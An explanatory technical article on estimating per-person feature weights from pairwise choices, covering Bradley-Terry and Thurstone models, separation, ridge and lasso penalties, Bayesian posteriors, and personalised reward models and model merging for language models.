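# Modelling individual human preferences from pairwise choices with per-user feature weights

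## What does it mean to give each person their own feature weights?

Preference modelling means using people's past choices to predict their future ones. Psychologists, economists, market researchers and computer scientists all do it, and much of their evidence comes from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and says which one they prefer. The options may be two pork roasts, two paths for a robot arm, two patients who need the same kidney or two answers from a chatbot.

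A model with per-user feature weights describes every option by a few numbers, its features, and gives each person one weight per feature. Each weight measures how strongly, and in which direction, the feature affects that person's choices. Once a program has estimated someone's weights from past comparisons, it can predict their answers to new ones, or steer an AI system towards what that person would probably want. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with mushrooms. A chef may want mushrooms that taste good, while a collector wants ones that look exotic, so the two give the same features different weights.

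### The model and a worked example

Write x for the list of an option's features and w for the list of a person's weights. The option's score for that person is the weighted sum

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Economists call this number utility, and machine-learning researchers call it reward. A positive weight means more of the feature makes the person more likely to choose the option, a negative weight means the opposite, and a weight of zero means the feature makes no difference to them.

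People do not always pick the option with the higher score. They get tired, they misread, and when two options are close they may pick one today and the other tomorrow. So the model turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A over B) = σ(w·x_A − w·x_B) = σ(w·(x_A − x_B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when the gap is zero, approaches 1 as the gap becomes large and positive, and approaches 0 as it becomes large and negative. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with features. Swapping the two options turns a probability of p into 1 − p, as it should if the order of the options doesn't matter. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) call this property complementarity in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* and make it their first axiom for pairwise choice.

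Suppose the options are AI answers with two features, brevity and warmth. Ana's weights are (1.2, −0.5), so she likes short answers and mildly dislikes warm ones. Answer A is one unit briefer and one unit warmer than answer B, so the difference x_A − x_B is (1, 1). The score gap is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and σ(0.7) = 0.67, so Ana should pick A about two times in three.

Ben has weights (−1.5, 0.6). He likes long answers and some warmth. For the same pair his gap is −1.5 + 0.6 = −0.9, which gives A a probability of 0.29, so Ben will usually pick B. Other pairs pull the two of them apart in other ways:

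| How A differs from B | Probability that Ana picks A | Probability that Ben picks A |
|---|---|---|
| one unit briefer and one unit warmer | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| one unit briefer, equally warm | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| one unit warmer, equally brief | 0.38 | 0.65 |

In the top row, Ana tends to choose the warmer answer although she dislikes warmth, and Ben tends to reject it although he likes warmth. Someone who saw only that pair could easily conclude, wrongly, that Ana likes warmth and Ben dislikes it. Peng and colleagues, using mushrooms as their example, point out that a comparison shows which one is better but not why. Finding out why requires a series of pairs in which the features vary separately.

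Weights fitted to real people can also show where those people disagree. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a thesis on teaching robots through comparisons, estimated such weights for participants in a driving study. The weights for keeping to the centre of the lane and for distance from the edge of the road varied widely between participants, while those for speed and avoiding collisions were very similar.

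### What a person's choices leave open

No number of comparisons could fully determine Ana's scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and so leaves each probability unchanged too. A score therefore has no natural zero. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), treated the origin of his scale as arbitrary and gave one of the options the value zero. This also means that a high score does not mean a good answer. Ana's choice between two answers will look the same whether she finds both excellent or both useless.

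Her choices also carry no information about a feature on which the options never differ. If every pair she sees contains two equally warm answers, the weight on warmth always multiplies zero, so any value fits. The same is true of facts about Ana herself, such as her age, which don't change with the answer she picks. Age can affect her predicted choices only by changing the effect of something that does differ. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives the example of age shifting the appeal of the bus relative to the car. The program prints a warning when a variable never changes among the alternatives. The problem is less obvious when two features always move together. If the briefer answer is always warmer by the same amount, only the sum of the two weights matters. Ana's weights of (1.2, −0.5) then fit exactly as well as (0.3, 0.4), the weights of somebody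 who mildly likes both.

The last gap concerns the size of the weights. Suppose Ana adds up the weighted features, a random disturbance shifts the result, and she picks whichever option comes out ahead. If s is the typical size of the disturbance, she picks A with probability σ(w·(x_A − x_B)/s). Doubling both w and s leaves this probability unchanged. Analysts usually remove this ambiguity by setting s to 1, so the weights reflect a person's consistency as well as their taste. Somebody with weights (2.4, −1.0) would pick A in the original pair with probability 0.80, compared with Ana's 0.67. That person may care twice as much as Ana, or may care equally and have disturbances half the size. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives a similar example with three specimens of unequal noise. Observers prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time and C to B 71 per cent of the time, yet the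 two distances on the underlying scale are clearly unequal.

The signs of the weights and their ratios don't depend on how noisy a person's choices are. Ana's weights of 1.2 for brevity and −0.5 for warmth mean that one extra unit of brevity makes up for 2.4 units of unwanted warmth. This ratio does depend on the units of the features. Measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words makes its weight a hundred times smaller without changing any prediction. Analysts often rescale features because large values can make the fitting software fail. Erickson (2020), in *Identification of inferential parameters in the covariate-normalized linear conditional logit model*, notes that rescaling is harmless for prediction but has side effects for interpreting the weights. The claim that brevity matters most to Ana is therefore meaningful only if one unit of brevity has been defined.

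Two people's scores therefore can't be compared directly. Ana favours A by 0.7 and Ben favours B by 0.9, but this doesn't show that Ben feels more strongly or that B is the better answer for the two of them together. Each number is in units of its owner's noise, and Ben may just choose more consistently. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, called his unit of measurement "frankly subjective". The signs of Ana's and Ben's weights are still comparable, as are their exchange rates and predicted probabilities. Adding up their scores requires an assumption about how one person's units relate to another's, which pairwise choices cannot supply.

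### Where the formula comes from

Thurstone began with the fact that an observer comparing the same two things on different occasions does not always give the same judgment. He supposed that each look at an object produces an impression, that these impressions vary around a typical value in a bell curve, and that the observer reports whichever impression is stronger at the moment. His law converts the share of times that A beats B into a distance between their typical values. In its basic form, the law applied to one observer. Extending it to a group in which everybody judges each pair once required another assumption, which Thurstone thought safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements", a phrase that fairly describes people with different feature weights.

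Working with one observer at a time was laborious, however. Thurstone explained in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that the law of comparative judgment, in its ideal form, requires several hundred judgments from a single person for every possible pair.

The formula with σ has a separate origin. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it in 1952 for taste tests, though Bradley writes in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo apparently had it first, in a 1929 paper on chess. Each option i has a positive "worth" πᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). If each option's score is the logarithm of its worth, this probability equals σ of i's score minus j's. In practice the results are very close to Thurstone's, since the logistic curve and the bell curve give nearly the same probabilities.

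One of the 1952 examples shows how pooling people's choices can hide their individual preferences. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets, so each diet came up in ten comparisons per taster. One taster chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. Fitted to each taster separately, the model gives diet 1 a probability of 0.10 of beating diet 2 for the first taster and 0.64 for the second. Fitted to the pooled data, it gives 0.37, which describes neither of them. The pooled data show no significant effect of diet (a chi-square statistic of 1.07, where about 6 would be significant), but the test for disagreement between the tasters gives 8.50, which is significant. Two people and thirty judgments are a tiny sample, but opposing preferences can cancel out in the same way in a sample of any size.

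Bradley and Terry gave every option its own worth, so their model cannot score an option that nobody has compared yet. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley-Terry model*, A. Springall in 1973 wrote the logarithm of an option's worth as a weighted sum of measured variables, or features. A new option then has a score as soon as somebody has measured its features. Every comparison also helps to estimate the same few weights, so a single person no longer has to judge every pair hundreds of times.

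Economists reached the same model through psychology. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), R. Duncan Luce derived the ratio rule from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. A table in the book shows that, for pairs, the rule's predictions are almost identical to those of Thurstone's simplest case. Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, circulated in 1972 and published in 1974, then made the probabilities depend on attributes of the options, such as the cost of a journey. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine drawing on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. The Nobel Prize's page on *Daniel L. McFadden* mentions forecasts of public transport use among the applications of the method.

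A transport planner wants to know how many people will take the train and has little need to know which ones. Greene (2014), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, quotes a 1999 complaint by the marketing scholars Greg Allenby and Peter Rossi that economists often treated differences between people as a statistical nuisance and used methods that could not estimate individual weights. Marketers had more use for individual estimates. In conjoint analysis, which market researchers developed from the 1970s on, respondents judge invented products that differ in several attributes at once, such as price, brand and battery life. The analyst then estimates how much each attribute contributes to the product's appeal, often separately for each respondent. Marketers call these contributions part-worths, and when they are estimated for each respondent, they are per-user weights.

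Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots on human judgments, adopted the formula but not the distinction between individuals. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt. A neural network gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is rating, and training adjusts the network until σ of the score gap matches the raters' choices as well as possible. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) likens this approach to assuming a single user whose preferences are the average of everybody's. The paper instead uses the formula from the start of this section, with a separate w for each rater and features that a network learns from many people's choices. The only extra data this needs is an anonymous label on each comparison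 showing which rater made it.

### Known people and new people

With a separate w for each person, there are two prediction tasks. The first is to predict new choices by someone whose earlier comparisons were used to fit the model, such as Ana's forty-first answer after she has given forty. The second is to predict choices by a new person, who has no weights yet. Barreto and colleagues call these intra-user and inter-user generalisation.

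The usual measure for both is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons not used in fitting for which the model correctly predicts the person's choice. To test predictions for known people, the tester holds back some of each person's comparisons, and to test predictions for new people, the tester holds back all the comparisons from some people. High accuracy on known people is only weak evidence of high accuracy on new people. It is unrealistic to expect 100 per cent on either task, because if Ana picks A two times in three, even a model with exactly the right weights will be wrong about that pair one time in three.

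The model can adapt to a new person by estimating their weights from their answers to a few questions, while everything it has learned about the features stays fixed. In the experiments of Barreto and colleagues, 30 comparisons were enough to replace the average score with one fitted to the new person. However, these people were simulated. Each one liked or disliked 13 properties of a text and always chose the option with the higher score, without the variation in judgment that Thurstone's model assumes.

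The two tasks also call for different data. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. Collecting more answers from the same raters can't lower the bound below a fixed level, while adding raters lowers it towards zero. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different rater. That plan is close to the worst possible for learning Ana's own weights, because learning them takes many answers from Ana.

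## How are one person's weights estimated from a few choices?

Suppose Ana has answered n comparisons, and somebody has already measured the features of every option she saw. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the features of the option she chose minus those of the option she rejected. The model gives her choice the probability σ(w·dᵢ). If her answers are independent of one another, the probability of all of them together, called the likelihood, is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

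ℓ(w) = Σᵢ log σ(w·dᵢ)

The weights that make ℓ(w) as large as possible are the maximum likelihood estimate. Ordinary logistic regression, the textbook method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, finds them using feature differences as the predictors. It needs no intercept, which would represent a tendency to pick the left-hand option regardless of its features. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, fitted this regression separately to each participant's choices in a study of kidney allocation. Including the patients' raw feature values as extra predictors did not improve the fit.

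The slope of ℓ(w) is Σᵢ (1 − σ(w·dᵢ)) dᵢ. Each choice therefore pulls the weights in the direction of its own dᵢ, and pulls harder the less probable the model had made that choice. Minimising −ℓ(w) is a convex problem, because −log σ(z) curves upwards everywhere (its second derivative, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is always positive). Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a program that keeps moving downhill approaches the same lowest value from any starting point. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, add that at most one set of weights can be best, provided the differences dᵢ span the feature space. Sometimes no best set exists.

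### Five choices and an infinite weight

Suppose Ana has seen five pairs of answers. The answers in each pair were equally warm, but one was a unit briefer, and she chose the briefer one every time. The likelihood then depends only on her weight on brevity, w, and equals σ(w)⁵. This is 0.21 at w = 1, 0.53 at w = 2 and 0.97 at w = 5. It keeps rising towards 1 as w grows, so no finite weight maximises it. Taken literally, the fit predicts that Ana will always choose the shorter answer. But someone who prefers shorter answers only 80 per cent of the time would make the same five choices about one time in three.

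If she had picked the longer answer in one of the five choices, σ(w) would equal 4/5 and the estimate of w would be log 4, or 1.39, indicating a moderate preference instead of an infinite one.

The same failure is harder to spot with several features. It happens whenever some set of weights scores every chosen option at least as high as the rejected one, because scaling up those weights never lowers the likelihood. Statisticians call this condition separation. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) distinguishes complete separation, where every chosen option scores strictly higher, from quasi-complete separation, where some pairs tie. Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that a finite estimate exists only when neither occurs.

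Even random answers separate if there are enough features. For somebody who tosses a coin each time, Candès and Sur put the threshold at one feature for every two comparisons, when both numbers are large. The transition around this threshold is more gradual in small samples. With five continuous features, ten random answers separate with probability 1/2, and twenty with probability about 1/100. Maximum likelihood needs more comparisons to avoid separation when a person's answers depend more strongly on the features, and no number is enough for a perfectly consistent person.

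### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

The usual remedy is regularisation. Ridge regression subtracts (λ/2)Σⱼwⱼ² from the log-likelihood, where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. In the five-choice example with λ = 1, the quantity to maximise is

5 log σ(w) − w²/2

Setting its slope to zero gives 5(1 − σ(w)) = w. As w rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so they meet only once, at w ≈ 1.18. The model now predicts that Ana will choose the shorter answer with probability 0.76. If one of her five choices had gone the other way, the equation would be 4 − 5σ(w) = w, giving w ≈ 0.68 and a probability of 0.66. That one choice still changes the estimate, but the estimate is now finite either way.

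Lasso subtracts λΣⱼ|wⱼ| instead. For the five choices, a positive weight must satisfy 5(1 − σ(w)) = λ, which gives w = 1.39 when λ = 1. The left side is below 2.5 for any positive w, so the weight is exactly zero when λ is 2.5 or more.

| Penalty | Weight on brevity | Probability that Ana picks the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | no finite value | approaches 1 |
| ridge, λ = 0.1 | 2.82 | 0.94 |
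| ridge, λ = 1 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| ridge, λ = 10 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| lasso, λ = 1 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| lasso, λ = 2.5 or more | 0 | 0.50 |

Ridge usually gives a feature that Ana ignores a small positive or negative weight, because her noisy answers happen to correlate with it slightly. Lasso keeps that weight at zero unless moving it away from zero would improve the fit at a rate greater than λ per unit of weight.

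Ridge and lasso also treat correlated features differently. In the earlier case, briefer answers are always warmer by the same amount, so the data determine only the sum of Ana's two weights, 0.7. Ignoring the shrinkage of the sum itself, ridge divides it equally, because (0.35, 0.35) has the smallest sum of squares. Under lasso, (0.7, 0), (0, 0.7) and (0.35, 0.35) all have the same penalty. When the correlation is strong but not perfect, lasso tends to give nearly all the weight to one feature, and chance variation in the data determines which. Elastic net adds the two penalties together, so it shares weight among correlated features as ridge does but can still remove features altogether. None of the three recovers Ana's real weights of (1.2, −0.5) or reveals that she dislikes warmth, because a penalty can select between weights that fit equally well but can't show which are true.

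Each penalty therefore rests on an assumption about people. Ridge suits someone to whom most features matter a little and none matters enormously. It is mathematically the same as assuming in advance that the weights follow a bell curve around zero with variance 1/λ. Lasso suits someone who attends to a few features and ignores the rest. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives the example of a smartphone buyer who cares about price, camera quality and interface design, but hardly about where the phone was made. Elastic net suits someone who cares about some groups of related features and not about others. All three pull the weights towards zero, but a penalty can instead pull them towards other people's weights.

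With a penalty, the units of the features affect predictions too. Measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words makes the ridge penalty on its weight ten thousand times smaller, so the estimate shrinks less. Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *To tune or not to tune*, therefore recommend first putting all features on a common scale, usually by giving each a variance of 1.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

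Most software picks λ by cross-validation. The program sets aside some of the person's choices, fits the weights to the rest under several values of λ, and scores each value by the probability the fitted weights give to the choices set aside. It repeats this with different choices set aside and keeps the λ with the best total score.

This goes wrong on Ana's five answers. All five favour brevity, so whichever one the program holds out, a smaller λ gives a better score. The program therefore picks the smallest λ it may try, which brings back the infinite weight. Now suppose one of the five answers had gone the other way. When the program holds out that answer, the remaining four are unanimous, and a tiny λ gives the odd answer a probability near zero, which is a terrible score. The best λ then rises to about 1.25, which is more than the value used above. The program therefore shrinks the weight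 least when the answers are unanimous, although that is when it most needs shrinking.

Šinkovec and colleagues found the same pattern in much larger samples. They simulated 72 medical scenarios, each with 1,000 datasets of 100 to 500 observations. The λ chosen by cross-validation and similar methods varied widely between datasets from the same scenario, and it mostly correlated negatively with the λ that would have worked best. A fixed λ of 2, which corresponds to a prior belief that one standardised unit of a feature probably changes the odds by no more than a factor of four, gave more accurate coefficients than tuning did. Only 10 or 25 per cent of cases in these simulations were positive, which makes tuning harder than it is for pairwise choices, but someone with ten or twenty answers has far less data than the smallest of these datasets.

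When the simulations included irrelevant features, however, cross-validation generally gave more accurate predicted probabilities than fixed penalties. The best λ for prediction was also larger than the best λ for recovering a coefficient, so the right amount of shrinkage depends on what the weights are for. The methods hardly differed in how well they ranked cases from less to more likely. Similarly, with Ana's five choices, every ridge penalty leads to the prediction that she will pick the shorter answer, and λ affects only how confident that prediction is. Held-out accuracy counts only right and wrong predictions, so it gives no basis for choosing between those values of λ.

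When many people have answered, an analyst can select one λ for everybody by adding up their held-out scores. A hundred people with twenty choices each supply 2,000 held-out predictions instead of twenty, so no single odd answer can change the result much. However, a common λ makes the same assumption about the typical size of everyone's weights, so it shrinks consistent people's weights too much and erratic people's too little. With ten or twenty choices per person, this error is probably smaller than the error from tuning λ separately for each person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) treats the ridge penalty for new users' weights as a setting of its method.

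The penalty should also lose influence as answers accumulate. Fifty unanimous choices with λ = 1 give Ana a weight of 2.82, the same as five choices with λ = 0.1, because only the ratio of λ to the number of choices matters in this case. For lasso, Yao and colleagues derive a penalty proportional to 1/√n when the log-likelihood is averaged over n choices. When the log-likelihood is summed, as it is here, the equivalent λ grows as √n. This is slower than the number of choices grows, so the penalty still loses influence.

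Firth's correction is a penalty with no λ to choose. It uses the Jeffreys prior, which adds to the log-likelihood half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how much information the data contain about the weights. With one feature and five unanimous choices, this is equivalent to adding half a choice in each direction, so the probability becomes 5.5/6, or 0.92, and the weight 2.40. Unlike ridge, the correction doesn't depend on the units of the features. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) studies it for models in which the number of features grows with the number of observations. Šinkovec and colleagues found it more stable than tuned ridge, but less accurate for coefficients than their fixed λ of 2.

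### Constraints on signs and sums

An analyst may know something about a weight before seeing any choices. Almost everyone prefers a lower price, for example, so a program can forbid a positive weight on price. Cousins and colleagues call the general assumption monotonicity: an option that is at least as good on every feature should be at least as likely to win. They consider it reasonable in some domains but don't claim that it always holds. A sign constraint stops a few noisy answers from giving a weight an implausible sign, but it also prevents the model from representing anyone who really has the opposite preference. If a designer had decided that brevity is always good, the best available weight for Ben, who likes long answers, would be zero. Sign constraints also don't prevent separation, since Ana's infinite weight on brevity has the permitted sign.

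Some models go further and require weights that are non-negative and sum to one, so that they can be read as shares of importance. This keeps the weights finite and produces exact zeros, because the sum of non-negative weights is what lasso penalises. But the constraint also fixes the overall size of the weights, which reflects how consistent a person is. If two options differ by at most one unit on each feature, their scores differ by at most 1, and no predicted probability can exceed 0.73. For somebody who always picks the shorter answer, the model would therefore predict that choice at most about three times in four. It also cannot represent dislikes or complete indifference. A separate multiplier for each person would restore the information about consistency, but in the five-choice example that multiplier would grow without limit.

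Capping the length of the weight vector is milder, since it allows weights of either sign, and it has the same effect as ridge with a suitable λ. Boerstler and colleagues instead rescaled each participant's weights to length 1 after fitting, which makes tastes easier to compare but can't correct a bad fit.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Louviere, Street and colleagues (2008) report in *Modeling the Choices of Individual Decision-Makers* that most researchers had long believed a reliable model of one person would need more questions than a normal survey could ask. They cite an extreme case in which one person judged several thousand pairs of colours. Their solution was to get more information from each question. A person who names the best and worst of four options shows which option they prefer in five of the six possible pairs. Frischknecht, Eckert and colleagues (2014), in *A simple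 method for estimating preference parameters for individuals*, modelled individuals' choices from small samples using weaker prior assumptions than the Bayesian methods common in marketing.

Suppose Ana's weights are 1.2 for brevity and −0.5 for warmth, and every pair she compares differs by one unit in each, with the directions varied independently. By the standard large-sample formula, 20 comparisons leave a standard error of about 0.55 on each weight. That is probably enough to establish that she likes brevity, but not that she dislikes warmth. Reducing the standard error to 0.25, which puts −0.5 two standard errors from zero, takes nearly 100 comparisons. If the differences in brevity and warmth have a correlation of 0.9, it takes about 630.

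*The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) notes that, in large problems, correlation between features does not affect whether a finite estimate exists, provided the overall signal strength stays the same. Correlation also does little harm to predictions, as long as it is the same in new pairs as in the old ones.

The effect of noise depends on what the analyst wants to know. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, study only the direction of the weights, which determines which option a person is more likely to prefer. Here, d is the number of features, ε is the permitted error in the direction, and β is the length of the weight vector, which is larger for more consistent people. They assume that the features follow independent normal distributions, and their formulas omit constants and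 logarithmic factors.

| Answers | Comparisons needed grow as | Effect of halving the error |
|---|---|---|
| mostly noise (β below about 1) | d/(β²ε²) | four times as many |
| moderately consistent (β between 1 and 1/ε) | d/(βε²) | four times as many |
| nearly deterministic (β above 1/ε) | d/ε | twice as many |

The more consistently a person chooses, the easier it is to estimate the direction of their weights, but the harder it is to estimate their size. Chardon and colleagues show that, with normally distributed features, the number of comparisons needed for a finite maximum likelihood estimate is proportional to β times d. Beyond that number, the excess prediction error, measured in log-likelihood, is roughly d/n. Yes-or-no features can require many more comparisons. If brevity always differs by one unit and Ana's weight on it is 4, she picks the longer answer less than 2 per cent of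 the time, or about once every 56 comparisons on average.

In all of these results, the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features. Lasso can weaken that dependence when only k of the d features matter. Yao and colleagues prove that its error then falls roughly as k·log(d)/n instead of d/n, provided the features are not too strongly correlated. With 100 features of which five matter, k·log(d) is about 23, far below 100. With five features of which two matter, it is about 3, and constants that the formula omits could easily cancel the gain. In their tests on language-model data, lasso raised accuracy by at least 3 per cent when a fixed network supplied 2,048 features, and it kept only 4 to 8 per cent of them. Those tests used 800 or more comparisons to fit one model for all raters, so they show that sparsity helps with thousands of features, but not that it would help with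 twenty answers from Ana.

For one person, then, a short list of relevant features helps more than a sophisticated penalty. With 40 answers per user, some of them generated by a language model, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit in using more than six features. But a list can also be too short, and no number of comparisons can make up for a missing feature. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) point out that hand-designed features speed up the learning of a user's preferences for a robot's behaviour, but may leave out something the user cares about.

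Boerstler and colleagues' two kidney studies show how reliably 60 questions can estimate a person's weights on four or five features. They fitted a separate logistic model to each session of 60 and checked how often two models of the same person agreed across all possible pairs of patients. The average was 85 per cent in one study and 83 per cent in the other. When they replaced the participants' answers with those of a fixed rule, the models still agreed only 90 and 89 per cent of the time, so more than half of the disagreement would have arisen even if nobody had ever changed their mind. Cousins and colleagues later pooled such sessions, which gave them hundreds of choices per participant. With that much data, regularisation made almost no difference. Plain logistic regression reached a held-out accuracy of 0.90 and 0.89 in the two studies, and elastic net reached 0.89 and 0.88.

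## What does a Bayesian estimate add, and which question should be asked next?

After five unanimous choices, ridge regression with λ = 1 gave Ana a weight of 1.18 on brevity and a weight of zero on warmth, because none of the five pairs differed in warmth. Somebody who had answered a hundred questions about warmth and shown no preference would also get a weight near zero. An AI system should behave differently in the two cases. A Bayesian estimate can distinguish them because it is a probability distribution over all the values a weight might have, rather than a single number.

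The analyst starts from a prior p(w), which says how plausible each set of weights is before Ana has answered anything. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability that those weights give to her choices:

p(w | choices) ∝ p(w) × Πᵢ σ(w·dᵢ)

The result is the posterior. The sign ∝ leaves out a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. Suppose the prior for each weight is a bell curve with mean zero and variance 1/λ, independent of the other weights. Its logarithm is −(λ/2)Σⱼwⱼ² plus a constant, so the logarithm of the posterior is

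ℓ(w) − (λ/2)Σⱼwⱼ² + constant

Ridge regression maximises this expression, so the ridge estimate is the posterior mode, the most probable set of weights under that prior. Lasso also finds a posterior mode, under a prior with a sharp peak at zero. That mode can include weights of exactly zero, even though the posterior probability that any given weight is exactly zero is itself zero.

A program can apply the rule one answer at a time, using each posterior as the prior for the next answer. The order of the answers doesn't affect the final posterior as long as Ana's weights stay the same.

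### Computing the posterior

A computer can evaluate the posterior at many values when there is only one weight, but ten weights with 20 values each would require about ten trillion evaluations, so analysts approximate the posterior instead.

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a bell curve that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Chopin and Ridgway (2015), in *Leave Pima Indians alone*, describe the usual recipe: Newton's method finds the mode, and the matrix of second derivatives at the mode gives the spread. For the choice model with a ridge prior, the curvature matrix is

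Q = Σᵢ σ(w·dᵢ)(1 − σ(w·dᵢ)) dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI

where I is the identity matrix, and the approximate posterior has covariance Q⁻¹. In the five-choice example, each choice adds 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18, and the prior adds 1. The total is about 1.90, of which the prior supplies more than half. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√1.90, or about 0.73, and the 95 per cent interval for Ana's weight on brevity runs from about −0.24 to 2.60.

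Direct numerical integration gives an interval from −0.16 to 2.75, so the approximation is good here. It is much worse with a weaker prior. When λ = 0.1, the bell curve gives a probability of about 4 per cent for a negative weight, but the correct figure is 0.5 per cent. Five unanimous choices rule out strongly negative weights but hardly restrict large positive ones, so the true posterior has a long positive tail that a symmetric curve can't reproduce.

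Markov chain Monte Carlo does not assume a shape for the posterior. The program starts from one set of weights and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new height to the old. The unknown constant cancels in that ratio. After many steps, the share of steps spent in each region of weights is about equal to that region's posterior probability, so the list of visited weights can stand in for the posterior. Newer versions use the slope of the posterior to make longer and better-aimed moves. The drawbacks are the computing time and the need to check that several separate runs agree.

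In variational inference, the analyst picks a family of simple distributions, and a program uses optimisation to find the member closest to the posterior. The most common family treats the weights as independent, which makes the estimates overconfident when features overlap. If two weights have a posterior correlation of −0.9, the estimated standard deviations are less than half their true size. In simulations of yes-or-no data from overlapping groups, *Fast and Accurate Estimation of Non-Nested Binomial Hierarchical Models Using Variational Inference* (2020) found that the scheme with the strongest independence assumption had noticeably lower accuracy and coverage than Laplace, while a scheme that kept the dependence between the two main blocks of coefficients did nearly as well as Laplace.

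For one person with a handful of features, the choice of method matters little. Chopin and Ridgway found that very basic methods are hard to beat on small datasets, such as a popular one with eight predictors, while few methods are competitive at around 100 predictors. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) shows that fast methods can fail badly on harder problems. It reports a diagnostic for which values above about 0.7 usually mean an approximation is unreliable. The Laplace approximation scored 58.7 and 19.3 on two real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

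The Laplace approximation is adequate for a few unconstrained weights and a moderately strong prior, especially when a program must recompute the posterior after every answer. Sampling is safer when there are many weights and few answers, or when the weights must be positive. Variational inference is useful when a service must update very many users at once.

### Acting on an uncertain weight

Averaging over the posterior makes predictions more cautious. The ridge estimate alone gives Ana a 0.76 probability of picking an answer that is one unit briefer, and averaging σ(w) over all plausible weights lowers this only to 0.75. The change is larger for pairs unlike the ones she has seen. For an answer three units briefer, the probability falls from 0.97 to 0.91.

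A system that only has to pick the answer with the higher expected score can ignore the width of the interval, because the expected score depends only on the average weights. The width matters when some mistakes do more harm than others. Under the Laplace approximation, there is about a 5 per cent chance that Ana prefers longer answers. A system should still give her the shorter one, unless wrongly shortening an answer would hurt her about 18 times as much as rightly shortening it would help.

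The interval for her weight on warmth runs from −1.96 to 1.96, as wide as it was before she answered any questions, which is a reason to ask her about warmth or to keep the warmth of the answers unchanged. If she had answered a hundred informative questions about warmth without showing a preference, the interval would be far narrower, and the system could vary warmth freely.

All of this depends on the prior and the choice model being roughly right. The credible intervals don't account for missing features or for users changing their minds.

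### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use a posterior over one person's weights to build a language model for that person. Their method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, starts with a library of experts, each a copy of the same base model, trained to score well on one reward, such as coherence or vivid imagery. It then merges the experts by taking a weighted average of their parameters. Earlier work on merging assumed that the user could supply the weights as numbers, but this method infers them from the user's choices.

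For each pair of outputs, the program computes the difference on every reward and divides by the largest difference in that pair. It then fits

P(A over B) = σ(w·d/τ)

where the weights w are non-negative and sum to one, and the "temperature" τ describes how erratic the person is, which weights constrained in this way can't express on their own. The prior treats all rewards alike, and its spread is fixed before any choices come in. A sampler draws 8,000 sets of weights from the posterior in four runs, and their mean becomes the recipe for the merge. With no choices at all, the result is an equal mixture of the experts.

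The tests covered radiology summaries with 29 experts, image captions with 21 and short stories with 16. The "users" were 19 personas played by language models, such as a ward clinician who hates omissions and an emergency doctor who wants one urgent conclusion. For each persona, the same language model made the choices and later judged the merged model's outputs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the method won after 100 choices per persona, excluding ties and verdicts that changed when the outputs swapped places.

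| Opponent | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal mixture of experts | 91.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| merge using maximum likelihood weights | 28.4 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| merge allowing negative weights | 24.3 | 15.6 | 33.2 |
| separate training for each persona | 37.9 | 7.9 | 36.1 |

Personal weights performed clearly better than equal ones, with some gain from only 10 choices. But the Bayesian weights performed worse than maximum likelihood weights on all three tasks, even with 500 choices. They were more stable with 100 choices or fewer, changing less when refitted to a different sample of the same persona's choices. They probably performed worse because the posterior mean stays nearer to an equal mixture, which produces less distinctive text. Allowing negative weights helped even more, which suggests that some personas disliked what certain experts had learned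 to do.

Good estimates of the weights also don't guarantee a good merge. In 125 of 126 tests on captions, at least one individual expert had a higher fitted score than the merged model. Using the weights to merge parameters requires the additional assumption that the best mixture of experts has the same proportions as the person's weights.

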